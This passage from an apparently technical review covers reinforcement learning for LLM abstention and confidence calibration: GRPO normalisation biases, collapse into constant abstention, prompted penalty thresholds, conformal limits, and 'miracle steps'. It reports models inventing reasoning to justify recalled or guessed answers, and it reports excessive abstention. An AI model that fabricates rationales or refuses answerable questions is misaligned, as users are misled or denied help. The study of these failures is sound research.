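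A larger group is more likely to include an abstention. If the model abstains 10% of the time, 34% of groups of four will contain at least one abstention, compared with 57% of groups of eight. Terven and colleagues tested the effect of group size by drawing eight responses per question and comparing them either all together or in two groups of four. The larger groups raised the average score on factual questions by 0.008, but the 99% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.034, and the score fell in one of the three training runs. Larger groups may help, but with an effect this small, they are no substitute for starting with a model that already abstains some of the time.

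### Collapse into constant abstention

The opposite failure, abstaining too often, starts when abstaining yields more reward than the model's current attempts. About 80 steps into training, Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on 10% of the easy puzzles and still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. The researchers interpret the recovery as evidence that the model was learning where to abstain and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles.

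The limit on response length probably contributed to the spike. At the start, about 25% of responses to easy puzzles and 90% of responses to hard ones ran past 4,096 tokens. Each of these counted as wrong and lost a further λ/2 for its format, which gave a total of −15 at λ = 10. Even if every finished solution to an easy puzzle had been right, the average reward for answering would have been 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 15 = −3. At λ = 1, the same calculation gives +0.375. Abstaining was therefore sensible at λ = 10 until the model could write shorter solutions.

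The model could recover because it still answered occasionally. When it abstains 97% of the time, 22% of groups of eight responses contain at least one answer, and a right answer among seven abstentions gets a positive advantage. When it abstains 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups contain an answer. If all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops. The λ = 20 model ended in this state, even though its threshold of 95% was only slightly higher than the λ = 10 model's 91%.

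Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. At λ = 20, a single answer among seven abstentions therefore gained 0.875 if right and lost 17.5 if wrong, so answering became more likely on average only if the model was right more than 95% of the time. With the division, the gain and the loss would both have been about 2.65, and a model that was right more than half the time would have drifted back towards answering. Normalisation could therefore have reversed the collapse, but it would have replaced the designer's threshold with 50%.

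### Normalisation and overconfidence

The same division can bias a model's stated confidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether an experiment will succeed. The model outputs a probability, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so giving the true probability should maximize the expected reward.

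Suppose the true probability is 80% and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. Both are scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, 90% earns 0.118 more than 80%; if it doesn't, 90% earns 0.693 less. On average the bolder prediction is behind:

$$0.8 \times 0.118 - 0.2 \times 0.693 \approx -0.044$$

With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% prediction gets +1 four times out of five and −1 once, for an average advantage of +0.6. Each rare, severe loss from overconfidence counts no more than each small, frequent gain.

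Larger groups reduce this effect without removing it. When predictions are near 80%, a small difference between them changes the reward four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Rewards therefore vary more in the groups that should correct overconfidence, and the division reduces those groups' influence the most. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias also reinforces itself, because it grows as the predictions become more extreme.

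The first test used synthetic questions with known probabilities. Qwen3-4B was then trained to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect cells. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, and doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
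|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic questions, standard GRPO moved every prediction to the lowest or highest value available. Accuracy did not reveal this problem. It was nearly the same for all four algorithms because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

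In ordinary RLVR, responses to the same question can be right or wrong independently, so the bias need not be as strong. It can still appear when a model gives the same answer to a question every time. If those answers are right on 80% of questions of some kind, each group is entirely right or entirely wrong, and the calculation with two predictions gives the same +0.6 for the RLCR reward. It is therefore better to leave out the division when training stated confidence with GRPO, and doing so adds no computation.

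### Stronger penalties for confident errors

A penalty can also enter after normalisation, where the division can't cancel it. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, do this with a method called ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error penalty). ACE multiplies the negative advantage of a wrong answer by

$$1 + \alpha \ln(1 + e^{c}), \qquad c = \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

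Here π(y) is the probability that the current model writes response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and α sets the strength of the extra penalty. "Confidence" means how much more likely the response has become, not the model's estimate of being right. With α = 1, the multiplier is 3.13 at c = 2, 1.69 at c = 0 and 1.05 at c = −3. Errors that training has reinforced therefore get the largest penalty, while those already becoming rarer get almost no extra penalty.

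ACE mainly improved results over many attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right was 93.5% before training, 91.3% after training with GRPO and 94.3% with ACE, so ACE recovered variety that GRPO had removed. The chance that a single attempt was right rose only from 73.4% with GRPO to 74.2% with ACE, which is within the margin of error. Two other models showed the same pattern.

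It is unclear how much of this gain comes from targeting confident errors. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the length of the response. For a 500-token response, c = 2 becomes 0.004 and the multiplier is 1.695, almost the same as the 1.693 for an error whose probability hasn't changed. They also tested a version that adds a penalty only when c is above zero, which reached 93.1%, between GRPO and the full method. Some of the gain may therefore come from penalising every error more heavily.

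Xu and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1 and did not test abstention. ACE changes which answers the model gives, but it provides no incentive to say "I don't know".

### Separate updates for the answer and its confidence

RLCR sums correctness and calibration into one reward, and GRPO then applies one advantage to the whole response. A good solution can therefore be penalized for a bad confidence statement, and a good confidence statement for a bad solution. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) instead calculate separate advantages for the solution and the confidence statement, and apply each only to its own part of the text.

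The table shows the difference for a group of four, with the mean subtracted and no division.

| Response | RLCR reward | Single advantage | Solution advantage | Confidence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Right, 90% confident | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Right, 20% confident | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, 10% confident | −0.01 | −0.59 | −0.75 | 0 |

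With a single advantage, training makes the third response's correct solution less likely because the model gave it low confidence. It also makes the fourth response's low confidence less likely, though that confidence was appropriate. Using separate advantages for the solution and the confidence removes both effects.

The confidence advantage compares right answers only with right answers and wrong answers only with wrong ones. Otherwise a confidence statement could earn credit merely because the solution before it was right. In the last row, the only wrong answer has nothing to be compared with, so it gets no signal. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32, which makes this less common, but it remains a weakness on questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

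On MATH-500, their 3-billion-parameter model had a lower calibration error than RLCR's (0.030 against 0.059) but slightly lower accuracy (67.9% against 68.7%). With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, and theirs had a lower calibration error than RLCR on MATH-500 (0.032 against 0.043) but a higher one on harder competition problems (0.126 against 0.092).

Separate advantages helped most clearly with the logarithmic score. When Pavlenko and colleagues put this score into a single reward, the model often stated very low confidence and refused to answer. With separate advantages, the calibration score has no influence on the solution, so the model is no longer rewarded for giving up. It reached 76.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, although it needed longer training than with the Brier score.

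Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use a similar separation and argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, reinforcing them also raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. But their derivation of how to improve calibration holds accuracy fixed, and higher accuracy would itself reduce the overconfidence, so the conflict is probably weaker than their result suggests.

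They trained Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate updates | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method without separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for separating the updates, because doing so improved both measures. The comparison with RLCR is less clear, because RLCR was nearly as well calibrated and its accuracy was only 0.9 points below that of the GRPO model with stated confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state a confidence at all.

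Ma and colleagues also changed the confidence target. A single right or wrong outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, so they combine it with the accuracy of the whole group. Using group accuracy alone raised the calibration error to 0.209, since right and wrong responses in the same group then have the same target. Using the individual outcome alone lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

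However, they penalise the absolute distance from this target, which doesn't always favour an honest statement of confidence. With equal weights and a group in which 70% of answers are right, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, stating 85% gives an average distance of 0.15, while stating 70%, its actual chance of being right, gives 0.21. Squaring the distance would make 70% the best confidence to state.

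Both methods keep a binary reward for the solution, so the model still has an incentive to guess and learns only to assign lower confidence to its guesses. To train it to abstain, a designer would have to give the solution a ternary reward, and some sampled responses would have to be abstentions.

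## Setting the cost of errors in training, in the prompt or afterwards

A designer can apply an error penalty λ at three points. They can include it in the training reward, as Mohamadi and colleagues did when they trained a separate specialist model for each penalty. They can state it in the prompt, next to the question. Or, after the model has answered, they can use a program to withhold every answer whose confidence score is below the threshold t = λ/(1+λ).

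The choice matters most when the cost of an error changes. Suppose a hospital decides that one wrong dose cancels out 19 right ones instead of nine. The threshold then rises from 90% to 95%. This requires a new model if the cost was set in training, a new sentence if it was set in the prompt, and a new number in a program if it is applied afterwards.

### Why the three coincide in theory

Suppose a model can estimate exactly the probability p that its candidate answer is right. After training on the ternary reward, it answers when p is above the cut-off t. If the prompt states the same scores instead, the model answers in the same cases. If the model reports its confidence as q = p and a program compares q with t, the program releases the same answers. Mohamadi and colleagues list the conditions for this equivalence: the candidate answers must be the same, the confidence must be calibrated,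 and the cut-off must come from the same penalty.

Real models meet these conditions only roughly, and the three approaches require different abilities. With a penalty fixed in training, the model only has to learn which kinds of question are worth answering and doesn't need a numerical estimate of p. With a penalty stated in the prompt, it has to estimate p and compare it with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) adds that abstaining must also be a reply the model will give. With a cut-off applied afterwards, a program makes the comparison, so only the estimate of p can be wrong.

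### Open rubrics

An open rubric is a question that includes its own scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose it because nobody can decide in advance how bad an error is for every user. Students guess less when an exam deducts marks for wrong answers, and a model that knows the scoring rule could likewise adjust how often it guesses.

A February 2026 test of the idea used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each question carried a confidence threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. At 75%, for example, the models were told to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and that an abstention would earn 75% credit. Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one.

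It did not rise enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment also included a check after answering. The model wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first one; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average scores when the penalty for an error is 1.

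| Model | Neither | Penalty stated | Agreement check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model. The check helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much, and the other two models more, even though it did not use the penalty.

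Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether developers would have a reason to adopt such a check. Ordinary accuracy gives them no reason to, because the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. With open rubrics, the check raised the score at every penalty above zero. At zero, the researchers replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers, which also raised the score, but by improving guesses rather than withholding them.

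A smaller comparison shows how strongly an extreme instruction can change a model's behavior. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When told never to abstain, it declined only 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of the questions it had originally declined were ones it would have got wrong.

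### Eleven models that kept answering

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and got very different results. They told the models that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and instructed them to give the answer with the highest expected reward. In a control prompt, they allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points.

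On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100 per wrong answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 responses, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, even a model with a 6% error rate averages 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56, so all 11 models would have scored higher by declining every question.

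The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. As the penalty rose to 100, GPT-4o's abstention rate went from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are real but small, given that answering requires 99% confidence at a penalty of 100 and the models' accuracy on these questions was between 24% and 74%.

Models that reason at length were no more responsive than the others. In one GSM8K problem, a man's salary rises by 40% and a woman's rises "simultaneously" by an unstated amount. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered $99,076.92. The grader marked this wrong, although it is the total if both salaries rose by 40%. Some errors on an easy benchmark may therefore come from faults in the question, which a model can't foresee by judging its own ability.

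### Do the datasets or the prompts explain the difference?

The questions probably explain part of the difference in abstention. The same 11 models answered MedQA and GPQA in the same multiple-choice format with the same prompt, but they abstained noticeably only on GPQA. SimpleQA is also hard, like GPQA, and it asks for isolated facts, for which "I don't know" is a natural reply, whereas a model can always make another attempt at a mathematics problem.

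Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a model that gets 36% of medical questions wrong has plenty of reason to abstain.

The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues gave the models the threshold directly, while Mohamadi and colleagues gave only points, so their models had to work out that a penalty of 25 means a threshold of 96%. The evidence suggests that this difference is not important. In a small side test, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they stated error penalties instead of abstention credit. Moon compared points with an explicit threshold of 75% in small open models, which abstained 24% of the time when given points and 20% when given the threshold.

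The two studies had no models in common, and those in the SimpleQA experiment were mostly newer. In Moon's experiment on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the same test, four small models given Kalai and colleagues' exact wording did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Since the questions were similar and the wording was the same, the rise in abstention seems to depend on the model.

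In all the studies, the models answered far too often when the penalty for errors was high, whether their abstention rate rose with the penalty or stayed flat.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model that abstains more often may be responding to the mere mention of abstaining rather than following the stated threshold. Moon separated the two explanations by testing 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the versions came from three stages of their training. Half the prompts contained only Kalai and colleagues' rule, and the other half added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

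| Abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than a point when the line was included, and lowered it by 5.5 points when the line was left out.

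The limited room above 93% does not fully explain why abstention failed to rise. It also failed to rise without the line, where there was plenty of room, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models whose abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with fixed confidence in its answer to a question should never decline the question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. One version did this, or switched back and forth in some other way, on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%.

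To test whether the problem was that the models didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each model its own answer with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt described the same choice without a question or an answer, which suggests that seeing an answer makes the rule harder to apply. Two 14-billion-parameter models did better, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, but neither applied the threshold to its own answers when it wasn't given the probability.

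Models can also err towards caution. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%. In Mohamadi and colleagues' test, the same model abstained on 21% of the GPQA questions at a threshold of 99%. Although the questions differed, a model that interpreted the thresholds sensibly would have abstained more often at 99% than at 10%.

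### Training one model on many stated penalties

Since prompting alone works poorly, Wu and colleagues tried training a model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to adjust its answers to the penalty on competition mathematics. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated t in the prompt and set the penalty to t/(1 − t).

This approach failed in several ways. The model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. The model declined too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy there often fell below that of a model trained on a binary reward. It also still gave wrong answers when the threshold required certainty. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to noise from a penalty that changed from question to question, which they say kept the model from settling on a coherent strategy.

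Their choice of thresholds probably made matters worse. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average penalty is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = \infty$$

A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold therefore faces an unlimited average penalty, and its best policy is to decline to answer anything it isn't certain of. This is consistent with the excessive abstention at t = 0, but can't fully explain it, because GRPO's normalisation reduces the effect of extreme penalties.

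Mohamadi and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained specialists. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model given the penalty.

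They explain this with a short derivation. The model's objective is the average, over questions and penalties, of its right answers minus λ times its wrong ones. If the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt states, the penalty averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{right} - \lambda \cdot \text{wrong}\big] = \Pr(\text{right}) - 3.6\,\Pr(\text{wrong})$$

Training can therefore make good progress by treating every question as if the penalty were 3.6, and learning to read the penalty from the prompt adds only the remaining improvement. On MATH, that remainder is small. The average score across the five penalties is 0.682 when each is matched with its own specialist, 0.654 when the λ = 2 specialist is used for all five, and 0.497 with the unpenalised model. A single fixed policy thus achieves 85% of the gain, which leaves an incentive of only 0.028 per question to learn anything more.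 A wider range of penalties would strengthen the incentive, though very high penalties risk collapse into constant abstention.

Terven and colleagues directly tested whether it helps to base the reward on the threshold stated in the prompt. Two of their four reinforcement learning variants used identical prompts, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. One variant's reward used the stated threshold, while the other's always used 75%. In tests at two new thresholds, 65% and 85%, the first variant showed no consistent advantage.

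Supervised examples may teach a model to adjust to the threshold more easily than a reward does, because they show it which questions to decline at each threshold. Moon first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of the test questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, when it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A second version, trained on examples at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It also scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, which it had not seen in training.

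This is the most encouraging result for stated thresholds, though it comes from a single training run that used 50% more examples than the first. It was also fragile, because when the prompt began with a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%.

### Choosing answers afterwards

If a program decides which answers to release by applying a threshold to a score, it never releases more answers when the threshold is stricter. The quality of those answers still depends on the score.

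Terven and colleagues compared two scores for candidate answers from an unchanged Qwen3-14B. The first is a confidence filter. It asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes z, the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False". It then converts z into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}}$$

Here α and β are fitted on 500 questions with known answers. Fitting them corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence, but with a positive α it can't change the filter's ranking of the answers. A wrong answer with a higher z than a right one still gets a higher probability.

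The second score comes from an answer selector, the separately trained judge that outscored reinforcement learning in the same study. It learned from 8,000 question-and-answer pairs. It can change the ranking because it can learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong.

On TriviaQA, the filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. With either method, about 4.5% of all the questions received a wrong answer, but the share that received a right answer was about 26% with the selector and about 16% with the filter. The finding held after a partial human check of the grading.

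The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where it still beat the filter but scored lower than always abstaining. The researchers had calibrated both scores on TriviaQA and did not refit them.

Moon found the same weakness and showed that its effect depends on which dataset is used for calibration. A cut-off calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than always abstaining. A cut-off calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was only too cautious. A confidence score that corresponded to a 75% chance of being right on TriviaQA evidently corresponded to a lower chance on PopQA.

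Recalibration needs few examples when they resemble the questions in use. With OLMo 3 and a threshold of 75%, the uncalibrated score did 0.89 points per question worse than always abstaining. After calibration on 100 labelled questions, it was 0.04 points worse. With 200 it was 0.02 points better, and with all 2,540 it was only 0.04 points better.

### Specialists against a cut-off

One model with a confidence score could serve every penalty, so a separate model for each may not be worth training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with an RLCR-style reward for accurate confidence. For each penalty, they applied the matching cut-off t and compared the model with the specialist trained for that penalty, using the same MATH problems. The last column gives the specialist's lead in points per 100 problems.

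| λ | Cut-off | Right: RLCR / specialist (%) | Wrong: RLCR / specialist (%) | Abstained: RLCR / specialist (%) | Specialist's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 / 88.5 | 11.3 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 87.6 | 7.4 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 6.1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 85.8 | 5.8 / 6.1 | 13.2 / 8.2 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 81.8 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 13.3 / 13.0 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 62.9 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 54.7 / 34.4 | +18.6 |

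The specialists perform better at every penalty above zero, and much better at a penalty of 10. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that small errors in confidence near the cut-off hurt performance considerably, and that a specialist avoids them by learning the decision itself instead of a confidence value.

The table supports the first part of this explanation. Moving the cut-off from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence in that range. Moving it from 83% to 91% withheld the answers to a further 41% of the problems, and 92% of those answers were right. They were just accurate enough to be worth giving at λ = 10, but the model's stated confidence in them was slightly too low.

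Part of the specialists' lead thus comes from taking the stated confidence at face value. At λ = 10, a cut-off of 83% would have raised the RLCR model's score by about 6 points and cut the specialist's lead to about 12. At λ = 2, a cut-off of 50% would have reduced the lead from 4.4 points to about 1. A designer can find such cut-offs by trying several on held-out questions and keeping the one with the best score at the intended penalty. (These two estimates are slightly generous, since they choose the cut-off on the test problems, but the researchers also chose each model's checkpoint on those problems.)

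A specialist seems worth training when the cost of errors is very high and stable. For moderate or changing costs, one model with a well-chosen cut-off performs almost as well and takes one training run instead of five.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

A designer may want a limit on errors that doesn't depend on the confidence score being calibrated. Conformal methods provide one by testing cut-offs on labelled questions. In a standard version, the designer first chooses the largest acceptable probability α of giving a wrong answer. For each possible cut-off, a program counts the number k of n calibration questions on which the system would release a wrong answer. It then uses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

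$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and does so at every stricter cut-off too. With 500 questions and α = 5%, k can be at most 24. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen question as if the system were going to get it wrong.

If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the chance that the system releases a wrong answer to it is at most α. More exactly, the method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the questions is equally likely. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence score is, because a poor score only makes the system abstain more often.

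The 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the error rate among released answers. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets the limit, although a user who acted on its answers would be misled half the time. The guarantee also covers only the average across all kinds of question, so dosage questions could have an error rate of 30% if they were rare and the system did well on everything else.

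The guarantee also does not hold when the questions differ from those used for calibration, which is when the selector and the calibrated cut-offs failed. A hospital that calibrated on adult prescriptions would have no guarantee for children's prescriptions.

The simplest form of the limit counts an invented acronym and a tenfold overdose as one error each. The designer can make it cost-sensitive by giving each wrong answer a loss between 0 and 1 according to its harm, and replacing k with the sum of these losses. The method then limits the average harm per question to α, as long as a stricter cut-off never increases the loss on any question.

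## Correct answers reached by fabricated reasoning

Error penalties, abstention credits and rewards for stated confidence do not depend on the steps before the answer, so a guess with a fabricated rationale earns the same reward as a derivation that ends in the same answer and stated confidence.

Suppose a model can't work out the answer to a question with four options, so it guesses one and writes three sentences to justify it. The verifier checks only the letter, so the response passes a quarter of the time. If two responses in a group of eight such guesses are right, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58. This makes every word of the two lucky justifications more likely, though they are no better than the rest.

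*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) separates rewards earned by sound reasoning from those earned by flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right option. If 40% of responses to four-option questions use sound reasoning and are always right, and the other 60% are guesses, a quarter of the guesses will also be right. These lucky guesses are 15% of all responses, so 27% of the rewarded responses contain flawed reasoning. With ten options the share would fall to 13%, provided that the extra options are plausible. A model that can easily rule out two of four options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

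With an error penalty above 1/3, a blind guess among four options loses points on average, but a correct guess still earns the full reward of 1, the same as a correct derivation. RLCR gives a correct guess 0.44 if the model honestly states 25% confidence. Neither scheme discourages a model from recalling the answer and inventing the steps. Such a model's chance of being right is close to 100%, so it should answer at almost any confidence threshold and state high confidence.

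### Flawed, fabricated and unfaithful steps

A flawed step is a mistake in a real attempt. In the dosage question, where a 72 kg patient needs three equal doses of 120 mg, a model might make two arithmetic errors that cancel out. A fabricated step is made up and leads to the result, such as the "standard adult dose" or the conditions that models invent for unanswerable problems.

Reasoning is unfaithful when the written steps did not produce the answer. A model might recall 120 mg from a nearly identical training question and then correctly write out 72 × 5 ÷ 3. Every step would be sound, but the model might still answer 120 mg for a patient of a different weight.

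A careful judge can find flawed and fabricated steps by reading the solution, but unfaithful reasoning may not be visible in the text. Detecting it requires an experiment, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

### Miracle Steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied false positives, meaning solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a binary reward, and four annotators examined its solutions to competition problems. They identified six types:

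| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a rule on three numbers and declaring it true for all | 21 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
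| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the right result with no derivation | 21 |

Some of these are only lapses in rigour. Miracle Steps are the closest to fabrication. In one example, the task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where it came from. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and presented it as the only solution.

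To find out how the model could reach correct answers with fabricated reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other false positives. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. The model can therefore often produce the right answer, or a shortlist containing it, before it does any reasoning. Mang and colleagues suspect memorised training data but note that their evidence is a correlation.

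Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only in this way, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose these for their tendency to produce false positives.

### Replacing the answer reward with a rubric

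Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model with a reward for the quality of the whole solution. They built it in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six faults. For instance, a solution had to check the conditions for each operation and connect each step to the one before. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.
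2. Gemini scored a varied set of solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

This smaller model supplied the reward for 200 training steps on about 9,000 problems. The trained model then solved 62.6% of the AIME 2024 problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training with a binary reward. When only the answer counted, the figures were 83.9% and 57.9%. These results don't measure how often a single solution is sound.

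Miracle Steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, in which small slips are more likely. The overall change still seems to be an improvement, since a harmless slip in a real derivation is less worrying than an unexplained jump.

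The reward model still made many mistakes. Even among solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions. In a human check, its final judgements were fairly accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model. However, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the rubrics or from Gemini's ability to judge mathematics.

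### Grading individual steps

A single score for a solution still gives its good and bad steps the same advantage. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model assess every step in 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. The judge found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers and 49.9% were right in solutions with wrong answers. A binary reward therefore reinforces the wrong steps in successful solutions and discourages the correct steps in failed ones.

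Their counts also show that 194 of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, though not necessarily a fabricated one. The judge found no wrong step in 18 of the 609 solutions with wrong answers, so it probably missed some errors.

Their alternative has GPT-5 compare successful and failed solutions to each problem and write a rubric of recommended steps, known pitfalls and optional bonuses. During training, a smaller judge model links each item to a step in the response. The recommended steps share a total of 0.8 points, the pitfalls −1 and the bonuses 1. If a rubric has four recommended steps and two pitfalls, a step that meets one recommendation but falls into one pitfall gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The program normalises this score against steps with the same number in the other responses, then adds it to the usual advantage for the final answer. (One weakness is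 that the second step of one solution may do quite different work from the second step of another.)

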